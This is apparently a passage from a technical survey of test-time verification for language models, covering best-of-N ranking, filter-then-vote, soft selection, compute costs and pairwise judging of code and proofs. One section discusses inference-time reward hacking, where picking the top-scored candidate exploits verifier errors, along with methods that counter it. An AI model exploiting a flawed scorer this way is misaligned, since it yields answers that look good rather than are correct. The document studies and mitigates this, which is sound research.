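| Llama 8B, trained | 59.6 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
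| Qwen3-4B, trained | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 | 54.5 | 57.4 |

With four times as many candidates, the prompted 7B and 8B verifiers lost 2.0 and 1.5 points on MATH500. These losses amount to ten problems or fewer, so they suggest a plateau more than a decline. The two prompted reasoning models gained 3.4 and 2.6 points between 32 and 64 candidates and nothing beyond 64.

Only the trained Qwen3-4B verifier improved at both steps, by 5.2 points in total. Training alone doesn't explain this, because the trained Llama verifier gained just one point. On GSM8K, where there was less room to improve, the trained Qwen3-4B verifier went from 93.0% to 93.3%. The experiments stopped at 128 candidates, so they don't show whether its accuracy would eventually decline.

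Accuracy clearly declined for some process reward models in the same comparison as the number of candidates grew. With EurusPRM-Stage1, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.0% at 32 candidates to 66.3% at 64 and 62.5% at 128.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured how accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. They generated candidates with a small Llama model and scored them with OASST, a reward model that outputs a single number. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had fallen to 71.5% by 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

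### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

Researchers call this decline reward hacking or over-optimisation. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the candidate with the highest score is the most likely to have been scored too high, and a larger batch is more likely to contain a large overestimate.

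Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the resulting loss. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of the score over the generator's own samples. If a sample is correct with probability $p$ and N is at least $1/p$, the gap between ranking and a perfect selector is at most a constant times

$$e^{-Np} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term reflects the chance that the batch has no correct candidate, and it shrinks quickly. The second reflects the growing risk of selecting a candidate whose score is badly wrong. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss grows like the second term. These are worst cases, so performance may never decline with a verifier whose errors fall on low-scoring candidates.

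Khalaf and colleagues describe the shape of the curve. Let $u$ be a candidate's score as a percentile between 0 and 1, and $r(u)$ the accuracy of candidates at that percentile. The highest of N percentiles has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so ranking's accuracy is

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

For the tail example, this gives $0.986^N-0.686^N$. By their theorem, accuracy changes direction at most once as N grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

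The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose the lowest-scoring 30% of candidates are correct, as are those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and all others are wrong. Accuracy with $N$ candidates is then $0.3^N+0.999^N-0.9^N$, which is 40% with one candidate, 28% with two, 64% with ten and 37% with 1,000. This curve has two turning points, which contradicts the theorem. The theorem's conclusion holds if accuracy rises with the score and then falls, which is the pattern people usually have in mind when they discuss reward hacking.

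### Capping N

The simplest remedy is to stop at the best N. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure estimates this N from candidates that have both a verifier score and a true label. It finds where the derivative of the accuracy integral is zero, which is at 9.06 candidates in the tail example. The paper also proposes drawing N at random, as one plus a Poisson variable, to approximate a theoretically optimal trade-off between a high score and staying close to the generator's usual output. In the tail example, this would reach at most 83% accuracy, slightly less than a fixed N of nine would.

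A cap chosen on labelled problems is a compromise between problems that need different caps. In the example where 2% of samples are correct, a batch capped at nine would contain no correct candidate 83% of the time. Huang and colleagues note that the right N for an individual prompt may be impossible to know. A cap also limits accuracy to the peak of the curve, while filter-then-vote in the tail example keeps improving beyond it.

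### Softening the selection

Soft best-of-N selects a candidate at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$ for a score $s$. At $\lambda=0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches ranking. Accuracy can depend heavily on $\lambda$. If the high-scoring wrong candidates in the tail example score 1.0, the correct ones 0.9 and all others 0.2, then accuracy approaches about 90% with $\lambda=7$ as N grows, compared with 46% with $\lambda=1$ and 13% with $\lambda=50$.

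When answers can be counted, there is little reason to choose the final answer at random. In the $\lambda=7$ case, the exponentially weighted vote described earlier would approach 100% accuracy with the same weights, instead of the 90% from random choice.

In a simulation by Khalaf and colleagues, the score was misleading only for the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more candidates, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave roughly 10% more true reward than ranking. The benefit was smaller in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which tested soft selection with 75 candidates on models that control robots. The better settings raised the rate of safe task completion about 8 to 9 points above the 43.8% achieved without a verifier. Very soft selection lost most of that gain, and no single setting was best for both completion and safety violations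 under every type of verifier error.

Huang and colleagues propose softening the choice differently, with a method called inference-time pessimism. It sets a cut-off so that the average excess of scores over it equals a chosen value $\beta$, counting the excess as zero for scores below the cut-off. It then selects a candidate from a fresh batch with probability proportional to its excess. With the scores in the tail example and $\beta=0.1$, the cut-off is about 0.59 and the method is right 94% of the time. They prove that its loss stays within a fixed bound however large N becomes, although a loss that starts below the bound can still rise towards it, reducing accuracy. The ideal $\beta$ depends on the verifier's error and on how often the generator finds good answers, both of which are usually unknown.

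The same problem can arise while a model is writing its solution, if a search always keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions. The method in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* instead accepts each proposed step with a probability that depends on the step's scores, then takes an ordinary vote over the finished solutions.

### Penalising unusual candidates

Yu and colleagues try to identify the candidates with the least trustworthy scores. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and use its prediction error to measure how unusual a new response is. They subtract a multiple of this error from each score before ranking. On GSM8K, this raised peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6%, and accuracy at 512 candidates from 71.5% to 81.1%.

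Most of the improvement came from the penalty itself. Ranking by the penalty alone reached 80.3% on GSM8K at 512 candidates. On BigBench-Hard it reached 22.1%, compared with 11.0% when combined with the reward model's score. For this reward model, choosing the most typical response was often better than using the score at all. Preferring typical responses is somewhat like voting, and it may also work against a correct solution that the generator rarely produces.

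### Voting among the top candidates

Rakhsha and colleagues keep the scores but replace the single winner with a vote. Their method repeatedly draws $m$ candidates from the batch, with replacement, and records the final answer of the highest-scoring one. It returns the answer that wins most often. No actual resampling is necessary, because if the candidates are sorted from the lowest score to the highest, candidate $k$ wins with probability

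$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m.$$

The method is therefore a vote whose weights depend on rank. If $m$ equalled N, the top candidate would appear in about 63% of the draws and win each of those, so the method would choose the same candidate as ranking. Rakhsha and colleagues use either $m=\sqrt N$, rounded down, or a value the program chooses from the batch.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with 128 candidates from Qwen2.5-3B. The scores came from a reward model that outputs a number, and the last column uses the automatically chosen $m$.

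| Benchmark | Highest score | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Vote among winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 63.95 | 66.40 | 67.45 | 69.95 |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | 49.00 | 52.50 | 53.10 | 56.45 |
| GSM8K | 80.95 | 80.40 | 81.25 | 82.85 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.70 | 76.20 | 54.90 | 77.40 |

The method beat ranking in 25 of 30 combinations of generator, reward model and benchmark. Its lead over a weighted vote was sometimes much smaller than in the table. With Llama-3.1-8B and a different reward model, the method and the weighted vote both scored 62.90% on MATH500, compared with 51.55% for ranking.

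Using $m$ candidates per draw instead of N does the most harm when the generator is weak and the scores are accurate, because a rare correct candidate then appears in few of the draws. The method can also delay a failure without preventing it. In the tail example with 200 candidates, $m$ is 14 and the correct answer wins about 82% of the draws, so the vote is almost certainly right. But $m$ grows with N, and if the high-scoring wrong candidates all share an answer, that answer wins most of the draws once N reaches 2,500 and $m$ reaches 50.

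*Best-of-Majority* reverses the order of the steps. It discards every answer whose share of the candidates is below a floor $\alpha$, and then returns the remaining answer with the best score. The floor limits how far the winner's score can be wrong. If an answer makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the generator's samples and its score is off by $\Delta$, it contributes at least $\alpha\Delta^2$ to the mean squared error. Therefore

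$$\Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha}},$$

and this limit doesn't depend on N.

In its experiments, each answer's score was the average over its candidates. With 500 candidates per problem from Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, choosing the answer with the best score gave 83.6% without a floor, and a plain vote gave 86.4%. Floors between 0.3% and 1.5% gave 86.0% to 87.4%, so the best floor solved five more problems than the vote and the worst solved two fewer. On AIME problems, choosing by score with a floor beat both the plain vote and score alone at every tested N from 200 to 2,000, while score alone tended to get worse as N grew.

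The floor must be below the correct answer's share of the samples, which is unknown and varies by problem. The proof sets it at three quarters of that share. A floor of 5% would remove the high-scoring mistakes in the tail example if no other samples gave the same answers, but it would also remove the correct answer in the example where only 2% of samples are correct.

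## What each method costs to run

Nearly all the computation in either method goes into writing text, first the candidates and then the rationales. Singhi and colleagues measure the total in units of one candidate. With $S$ candidates, $V$ verifications of each, and verifications $\lambda$ times as long as a candidate, the cost is

$$C = S(1+\lambda V).$$

The formula uses the usual estimate that a model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ arithmetic operations per token. If a candidate has $T_S$ tokens and a verification has $T_V$, the total is $2P(T_S S + T_V SV)$ operations. Dividing by $2PT_S$ gives the formula, with $\lambda = T_V/T_S$.

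Self-consistency runs no verifications, so 64 samples use 64 units of compute. With the same 64 units, a system can write 32 candidates and one verification of equal length for each. If each candidate instead gets 32 verifications, each twice as long as the candidate, the total is $32\times(1+64)$, or 2,080 units.

Singhi and colleagues used $\lambda=2$ for trained verifiers and $\lambda=1$ for prompted ones. They based these values on their limits on output length, so the actual ratios may differ.

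The formula also assumes that the generator and verifier are the same size. If they aren't, $\lambda$ has to be multiplied by the ratio of their parameters, counting only those that are active for each token. For example, gpt-oss-120b, the stronger verifier in the previous experiments, uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. Each token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as one from a 4-billion-parameter generator, although the model needs far more memory.

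Prices and delays usually rise more slowly than model size. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* estimates that the arithmetic per token is proportional to the number of parameters, while the commercial price grows as about the 0.7 power of that number and the delay as about its square root. By this estimate, each token from a verifier ten times the generator's size requires 10 times as much arithmetic, costs about 5 times as much and takes about 3 times as long.

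### Reading a verdict or a probability

A verifier has to compute the probability of "Yes" before it can output a verdict, so recording that probability takes almost no extra computation. Filter-then-vote and probability ranking therefore take nearly the same amount of computation when they use the same rationales. The main exception is when a service doesn't provide token probabilities, because ranking may then need extra rationales to estimate the score from verdicts. For both methods, the amount of computation depends on whether the verifier writes rationales, how many it writes, and for which candidates. Both can skip verification when all candidates give the same answer.

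Filter-then-vote can sometimes stop early. Suppose five of eight candidates share one answer and the other three share another. If four of the five pass the filter, the other three can't win, so the verifier doesn't have to check them. Similarly, if a candidate needs two positive verdicts out of three to pass, the verifier can skip the third when the first two agree. If each verdict is positive with probability 0.8, this reduces the average from 3 verdicts per candidate to 2.32.

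Ranking can skip fewer checks by stopping early, because any unchecked candidate with a different answer could still have the highest score. Stopping early also means running the checks one after another, which takes longer than running them all at once.

### Scores without a rationale

The formula above counts only output tokens, so it understates the arithmetic needed for a direct score, which outputs just one token. The verifier also has to read the whole problem and solution, and reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. If the verifier is as large as the generator, a direct score can therefore take nearly as much arithmetic as writing the candidate solution did.

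A model reads much faster than it writes because it can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. A generator that scores its own candidate can also reuse stored results from writing it, so it only has to process the yes-or-no question, provided that the question comes directly after the original prompt and solution. For reasoning models, giving the verifier only the final solution, without the long reasoning before it, also reduces the amount of text to process.

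A small classifier takes less computation and less time than a generative verifier. Montgomery and colleagues timed their 1.5-billion-parameter classifier and Heimdall, a generative verifier, on AIME 2025 candidates from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Heimdall was trained from the same model as the generator. The table gives the average seconds per problem on one H100 GPU.

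| Candidates | Writing the candidates | Classifier | Heimdall, two rationales per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 0.05 | 552 |
| 4 | 288 | 0.21 | 657 |
| 16 | 783 | 0.83 | 1,826 |
| 32 | 1,434 | 1.66 | 3,424 |
| 128 | 5,514 | 6.65 | 13,161 |

Generating four candidates takes hardly longer than generating one because the GPU can generate them in parallel. Verification with two rationales takes about twice as long as generating the candidates, and it can't start on a candidate until that candidate is finished.

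The classifier's advantage is smaller in arithmetic than in time. Writing 32 candidates took $2.0\times10^{16}$ operations, and the classifier added 2%. Heimdall added about 150%, even with one rationale per candidate. The classifier needs less arithmetic than a direct score from a large model mostly because it is smaller. A 32-billion-parameter verifier reading the same text would add more than 40%, even if it wrote only one token.

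At equal compute budgets, the classifier was also the better choice unless the budget was large. Montgomery and colleagues used its scores in a weighted vote or in pessimistic verification, the rule that penalises answers with few votes. This approach was more accurate than Heimdall with its own version of pessimistic verification, by 6.1 points at $5\times10^{15}$ operations and by 2.5 points at $10^{16}$. With two rationales per candidate, Heimdall moved ahead only above $2.2\times10^{16}$ operations, slightly more than the number needed to write 32 candidates. With one rationale, it never moved ahead, even with 128 candidates.

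The largest reported difference, 15.3 points at a budget of 13.8 minutes, is misleading. According to the reported timings, 13.8 minutes is enough to write one candidate and have Heimdall check it twice, which leaves nothing to select from, or to write about 16 candidates and score them with the classifier. The comparison therefore appears to measure mainly the benefit of having more candidates. At 15.7 minutes, which is enough for four candidates checked twice or about 20 scored by the classifier, the difference was 2.8 points, less than one of the 30 AIME problems is worth.

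A larger classifier can be worthwhile when there are many candidates. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues compared classifiers with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, an earlier version of the study. The two performed about equally well with few candidates, but the larger one did better as the number grew, probably because larger batches contain more wrong solutions that look convincing.

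### More candidates or more verification

Papers often compare a verifier with self-consistency at the same number of candidates, which leaves out the compute used for verification. In Singhi and colleagues' tests on MATH, a trained Llama-3.1-8B verifier with 32 rationales per candidate needed a quarter as many candidates to match self-consistency. But generating and verifying a candidate took 65 times as much compute as generating it alone, so this approach used about 16 times as much compute in total. Across all the combinations of candidates and rationales they tried, the verifier needed at least 8 times the compute of self-consistency to match it.

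Both compute columns in the next table are multiples of the compute that self-consistency needed to reach its best accuracy. The same model wrote the candidates and the rationales, with extra training for the verifier where stated.

| Model and task | Compute to match self-consistency | Compute for the reported gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8 points |
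| Qwen2.5-7B, trained verifier, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | accuracy nearly doubled |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier, GPQA-Diamond | not stated | 256× | 2.5 points |
| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5 points |

Self-consistency outperformed the verifier at low compute budgets but stopped improving at around 128 samples on MATH. Beyond that point, only the verifier improved with more compute. Its gains were largest on hard problems, where it solved up to 30% more problems than self-consistency.

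All these figures are rough. The experiments doubled the number of candidates or rationales at each step, so the multiples could be off by a factor of about two. The test sets were also small, with 128 problems from MATH, 64 from GPQA-Diamond and 30 from each AIME competition. A gain of 3.8 points on MATH is about five problems, and 2.5 points on AIME is less than one problem.

The compute required depended heavily on the verifier's quality. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the trained verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that the prompted one used to reach the same accuracy. Even so, most configurations needed at least 32 rationales per candidate for good results.

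In all these runs, Singhi and colleagues returned the candidate with the highest average score. They did not test filtering or weighted voting, so the 8-fold and 128-fold figures apply only to ranking. Filtering might become worthwhile at a much lower compute budget, because it still uses the vote and can work with a single verdict per candidate. If each verification is as long as a candidate, filtering with one verdict per candidate takes twice the compute of voting alone. Filtering is then the better use of compute if it improves accuracy more than doubling the number of samples would.

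The Critic-CoT results of Zheng and colleagues allow a rough check. On MATH500, filtering 96 candidates was 1.2 points more accurate than a plain vote over 512. With one critique per candidate, the filtered vote uses less compute if a critique is no more than 4.3 times the length of a solution. The accuracy difference is only six problems, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the critic. But it suggests that filtering can beat extra sampling at a few hundred units, well below the 2,080 units in the example above.

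### Dividing a budget

A system that verifies its candidates also has to divide the budget between writing more of them and checking each one more often. Singhi and colleagues sampled up to 128 candidates per MATH problem and 128 verifications per candidate with Llama-3.1-8B. For each budget, they found the most accurate combination and fitted power laws to the results:

$$S_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.57},\qquad V_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{0.39}.$$

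With ten times the budget, the best number of candidates is therefore about 3.7 times as large and the best number of verifications about 2.5 times as large. The exponents for candidates and verifications were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. In all three cases, the best number of candidates grew faster than the best number of verifications.

These laws can't hold at every budget. When $V$ is large, the total compute is close to $\lambda SV$, so the two exponents have to add up to about 1. For Llama-3.3-70B they add up to 1.12, which would make compute use grow faster than the budget. A sum that high is possible only while $V$ is small and writing the candidates still takes a large share of the compute.

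*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested whether the first pair of exponents works as a general rule. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the candidates. Each verifier call went to one of eight language-model judges, chosen at random, and counted as much against the budget as generating a candidate. The system returned a random candidate from those that passed a majority of their calls, with no vote among them, and failed if none passed. The table shows how many percentage points each way of dividing the budget fell below the best one in hindsight, averaged over budgets from 16 to 1,024 units.

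| Way of dividing the budget | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen from labelled examples | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Exponents of 0.57 and 0.39 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one call per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine calls per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The exponents worked well on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. Singhi and colleagues derived them for ranking with a single verifier, so using them in a different setting tests whether they transfer.

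The judges' errors explain why the best number of calls differed between MATH-500 and GPQA. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong candidates were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking more judges couldn't remove them. Going from one call to nine raised the pass rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct candidates, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. On GPQA, nine calls passed a quarter fewer wrong candidates than one call did, and 7% more correct ones.

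The first row of the table uses SPLIT, a planning method that estimates problem difficulty and the verifier's error rates from a labelled pilot, then predicts the accuracy of each possible division of the budget. The pilot had 32 candidates for each of several hundred problems, so the method makes sense only if the system will face many more problems of the same kind.

Stopping at the first accepted candidate saved another 5% to 25% of the budget on programming problems, with about the same success rate. This suits a system that would return any accepted candidate. Voting needs several accepted candidates, so it must continue past the first.

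### Choosing what to verify

If a cheap score is available, the system can reserve expensive checks for promising candidates. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, derive the best rule for a system that keeps sampling until a candidate passes. Let $g$ be the cost of writing and scoring one candidate, $v$ the cost of a check, and $h$ the probability that a candidate with a given score will pass. The system should check a candidate only if $h$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$ that solves

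$$v\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h-\tau,0)\big]=\tau g.$$

Suppose generating a candidate takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 2. A fifth of the candidates have high scores and pass 60% of the time, and the others pass 5% of the time. The threshold for checking a candidate is then a pass probability of 0.17, so the system should check only the high-scoring ones. It uses 11.7 units on average until one passes, compared with 18.75 if it checks every candidate. If a check took only 0.1 units, the threshold would fall to about 0.015 and the system should check them all.

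In practice, these probabilities are unknown and differ between problems. Dughmi and colleagues propose ADAP, which adds candidates in each round and checks those with the highest scores until one passes. They compared it with a policy that wrote and checked a fixed number of candidates for every problem, using only problems with at least one correct sample. Solving all of these problems with ADAP cost 2.9 times less on average on competition mathematics and 5.5 times less on LiveCodeBench.

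These experiments checked candidates against the correct answer or with hidden tests. A generative verifier, however, sometimes passes wrong candidates, so a system that stops at the first pass would sometimes return a wrong answer. A more cautious system would use a classifier to choose which candidates get rationales, then vote among those that pass.

Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, consider verifiers that run several different checks, such as one for the numbers and one for the logic. A candidate has to reach a threshold on every check, so a failure on a cheap one can save the expensive ones. Their algorithm, BMA-GAI, also gives priority to candidates that it can approve at low cost. The number of repetitions a check needs is proportional to

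$$\frac{1}{(\mu-\xi)^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the candidate's average score on the check and $\xi$ is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a candidate that averages 0.6 needs 16 times as many repetitions as one that averages 0.9.

The algorithm limits the risk of approving a candidate whose true average is below a threshold. It can still approve a wrong answer, because a verifier can pass the same mistake every time. It is also designed to approve as many candidates as possible, whereas best-of-N needs only one final answer.

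A system can also save verifier calls by checking only some of the steps in a solution. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) describes a step-by-step search that chooses which intermediate steps to verify. On MATH-500, this method reached 51.8% accuracy with 54 verifier calls per problem, while verifying every step reached 45.0% with 64 calls.

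In the Putnam experiment of *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, voting on specific alleged errors rejected 86.2% of invalid solutions, compared with 41.4% for repeating the verdict on the whole solution. Both methods used about 128,000 tokens per solution and could reject at most 5% of valid solutions. Training the model that judged the alleged errors raised the rate for voting to 94.8%.

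### Newer models

The 2025 warning against ignoring the compute used for verification still applies, but the 8-fold and 128-fold figures are probably out of date for systems with a strong verifier. Even in the original study, the two strongest models needed only 4 times the compute to match self-consistency, the lowest multiple of any model tested. No one seems to have repeated the full matched-compute comparison with models from 2026.

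In an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, checking by gpt-oss-120b gave higher accuracy than the vote and at most doubled the number of tokens. This overhead is far below the multiples in the 2025 study because the checker wrote one analysis per contested problem instead of up to 32 per candidate. The procedure depends on a strong checker, since it lowered accuracy when the solvers did the checking themselves.

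Evidence from the newest models is mixed. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B wrote eight answers to each question about a long video. A verifier then watched the video, read all eight and chose an answer in a single pass, so the study tested neither filtering nor ranking by probability. On the Video-Holmes benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol as the verifier was right 62.0% of the time, compared with 58.9% for a plain vote. Doubling the candidates to 16 raised the vote only to 59.0%, so more sampling would not have produced the same gain. However, the verifier sometimes chose an answer that none of the candidates had given, and if those choices don't count, the gain is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

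On VRBench, where the vote was about 91% accurate, verification with GPT-5.6 Sol lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and verification with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 lowered it by 3.3. No verifier in the study improved on a vote that was more than about 87% accurate. Measuring the vote's accuracy on labelled questions is therefore a cheap way to tell whether verification is likely to be worth paying for.

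The study also had each verifier answer the questions without the candidates, which shows when generating candidates is wasteful. On TempCompass, Muse Spark 1.1 beat the vote by 7.9 points when it chose among the eight candidates. It was 1.1 points more accurate answering alone than when it chose among the eight candidates, so it could have done better without generating any candidates. The study gives no token counts or prices, so we can't tell from it whether a verifier is a better use of a fixed budget than more samples.

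For long agent tasks, generating the candidates alone can be expensive. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) spent over $100,000 collecting about 26,000 attempts at office tasks from Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, or roughly $4 per attempt. Ten attempts at a task therefore come to nearly $40 before any verification. Each model then checked its own attempts against the source files and selected one, which raised the average score over a single attempt by 4.4 points for Gemini and 4.1 for Claude. A verifier with the same files and tools but without the checking procedure achieved only about half that gain.

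## Code, proofs and other outputs that cannot be counted as votes

Filter-then-vote can't choose among the candidates that pass if no two of them match, because each has one vote. Two correct programs may not have a single line in common, unlike two correct answers to an arithmetic problem, which are the same number. Proofs, essays and the patches that software agents write vary as much as programs do.

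Picking a passing candidate at random limits accuracy to the share of passing candidates that are correct. Suppose a quarter of all candidates are correct, and the verifier passes 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. About 47% of the passing candidates are then correct, however many the generator produces. If the correct candidates shared an answer and the wrong ones gave scattered answers, a vote over a large batch would almost always be right.

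A probability score still ranks the candidates that pass, but as with any ranking, one badly overrated candidate can win.

### Grouping programs by what they do

A system can still vote on programs by running every candidate on the same inputs and grouping those that produce identical outputs. It then returns any program from the largest group. The correct outputs don't have to be known, so a language model or a random generator can supply the inputs.

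Suppose the task is to find the second-largest distinct number in a list, and five programs pass the filter. Given 3, 1, 2, all five return 2. Given 5, 5, 4, three return 4, while the other two return 5 because they count the repeated number twice. Grouping the programs by their outputs on both lists puts the three correct ones in the larger group. With only the first list, all five would form a single group.

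How programs are grouped therefore depends on the inputs. Easy inputs leave correct and incorrect programs in the same group. Correct programs can end up in different groups if the task allows several valid outputs, such as any shortest route through a maze. Programs that misread the task in the same way also form a group, just as matching wrong numerical answers do. The system can't distinguish a correct but very slow program from a fast one unless it also records running times.

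### Choosing among the programs that pass

Another option is to apply a second rule to the candidates that pass. Ahmad, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) did this for competition programming in *OpenCodeReasoning-II*. They collected about 2.5 million Python and C++ solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and had QwQ-32B write a critique of each, ending in "right" or "wrong". They then trained Qwen2.5 models on this data to write programs and critique them.

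Ahmad and colleagues also tried finer verdicts, with either three categories or a rating from 1 to 5. They kept the two-way verdict because DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B mostly gave extreme verdicts, such as 1 or 5. This fits the earlier finding that the verdict is usually close to certain once the rationale is written.

At run time, the model writes ten programs and critiques each one. From those judged correct, the system returns the program whose critique had the shortest reasoning. This rule draws on research linking longer reasoning to wrong answers. It worked considerably better than choosing at random among the programs judged correct, perhaps because the model ends a critique sooner when it finds nothing suspicious.

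The table gives accuracy in per cent on 279 LiveCodeBench problems. Qwen3-32B had no training on the critiques.

| Model and language | One program | Selected from ten | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B, Python | 55.2 | 60.2 | 67.7 |
| Trained 7B, C++ | 51.8 | 54.1 | 69.9 |
| Trained 32B, Python | 61.3 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained 32B, C++ | 59.8 | 60.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, Python | 63.6 | 67.4 | 77.4 |
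| Qwen3-32B, C++ | 61.9 | 63.8 | 75.3 |

The largest gain was 6.1 points, or 17 problems, which is 43% of what a perfect selector would have gained. In C++, the same model gained only about two problems.

With up to 100 programs per problem, selection stayed more accurate than using a single program but stopped improving, partly because the verdicts were weak on hard problems. The 32B model judged all ten Python programs correctly on 92.5% of easy problems and 17.1% of hard ones. This measure is strict, since a critic whose verdicts were independent and each 84% likely to be right would also judge all ten correctly only about 17% of the time.

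The length rule may be the other reason. The shortest of 100 critiques is an extreme value, so choosing it can go wrong in the same way as choosing the highest score. Ahmad and colleagues compared the rule only with random choice, not with obvious alternatives such as repeated verdicts or the probability of "right".

### Comparing candidates with one another

A verifier can also read several candidates together and pick the best one. *GenSelect* puts up to 16 solutions in one prompt and runs a knockout tournament for larger batches. With 64 solutions, four groups of 16 and a final between the winners take five calls, while a knockout between pairs takes 63.

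QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions to each of 256 competition problems in mathematics and also acted as the judge.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 68.4 |
| 72-billion-parameter classifier | 66.8 |
| Yes-or-no judging of each solution | 69.1 |
| One GenSelect tournament | 72.1 |
| Vote over eight GenSelect tournaments | 73.4 |
| Oracle | 85.2 |

A single tournament solved about eight more problems than judging each solution separately, and about nine more than the vote. Accuracy stayed between 72.1% and 72.6% for groups of 2 to 16.

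GenSelect also did well against a vote with the same number of model calls. With DeepSeek-R1-0528, 16 solutions and 16 selections gave 87.1%, while a vote over 32 solutions gave 84.4%. With a quarter as many calls, the vote was ahead by 0.4 points. With QwQ-32B, GenSelect was ahead at every budget tested, by 2.7 to 3.9 points.

All of these problems had final answers, and the prompt told the judge to group the solutions by answer. This let the judge see which answers were common, which may explain some of its advantage over separate judging. Programs and proofs don't provide this information, but repeated tournaments between them can still be combined by counting how often each candidate wins.

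*V1* (Singh, Li et al., 2026) tested pairwise comparison on programs. Its judge reads two candidates at a time and rates each from 1 to 10. Each comparison is weighted by the gap between the two ratings divided by 9, with a small fixed minimum. A candidate's score is the weighted share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. For example, a program that wins one comparison 9–3 and loses another 6–7 scores 0.86. Once every candidate has had a few comparisons, the remaining comparisons go to pairs with similar scores. Sixteen candidates need at most 48 comparisons, instead of the 120 needed to compare all pairs.

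gpt-oss-20b solved 73.3% of 165 problems from the CodeContests benchmark when it chose between programs by comparing them with each other, and 66.1% when it rated each program separately. Comparisons also did better on real software bugs. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, then judged them from the issue and the patches alone. Taking the first patch fixed 26.3% of the issues, choosing by separate ratings fixed 28.3%, and choosing by comparisons fixed 33.3%.

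Rating candidates separately often failed because too many got full marks. On one problem, 12 of 16 programs received 10 out of 10, and the selected program was too slow for large inputs. But this baseline used only one written rating per candidate. Averaging several ratings, or taking the expected rating from the token probabilities, might have broken many of the ties.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger form of separate judging, which averages 32 judgements of each proof. Neither this average nor a tournament of all pairs was consistently better across two models and two benchmarks. Comparison may therefore help most when the alternative is a single coarse rating. The evidence is limited, though, because experts have to grade the proofs, which keeps the tests small.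 One of the benchmarks has 29 problems, only 14 of which have a correct proof to select. The selection test in *ProofVerifier* (2026) has only 18 problems but still required 864 graded proofs.

Mahdavi and colleagues also combined the two methods. A knockout tournament reduces 256 proofs to 16, and the final choice is based on 32 judgements of each remaining proof. This takes 752 calls, compared with 8,192 for judging every proof 32 times and 32,640 for comparing all pairs. On one hard problem from the 2025 US olympiad, the combined method chose a correct proof half the time, while a tournament alone never did.

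Comparison also suits free text, where "correct" may have no clear meaning. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained a critic to tell an expert's answer from a model's or declare a tie. The training needs only expert examples, so it works for poems as well as mathematics. In mathematics, a knockout tournament among 16 answers raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. Poems have no answer key, so the study used GPT-5 to judge them, which makes that evaluation only as reliable as GPT-5's judgments.

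### Ranking agent runs by the probability of "Yes"

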